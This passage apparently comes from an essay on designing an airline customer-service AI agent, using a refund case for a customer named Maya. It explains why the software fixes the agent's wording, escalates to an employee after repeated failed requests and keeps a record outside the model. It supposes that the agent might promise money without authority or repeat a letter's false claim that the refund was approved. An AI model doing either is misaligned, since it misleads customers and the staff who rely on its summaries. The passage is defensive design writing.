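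The agent could still promise Maya the money, so the software supplies the wording here too. It tells her that the agent can't approve this refund but can ask an employee to review it. She rejects the offer and asks again. The record now shows two failed requests for the same refund, so the software transfers her to an employee who can make exceptions. Without a limit on failed requests, she might hear the same refusal until she hung up.

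The employee sees the new flight, the $165 charge, the letter and the rejected refund. Without a record outside the model, the employee would have to rely on the agent's summary, which might repeat the claim in the letter that the airline had already approved the refund.
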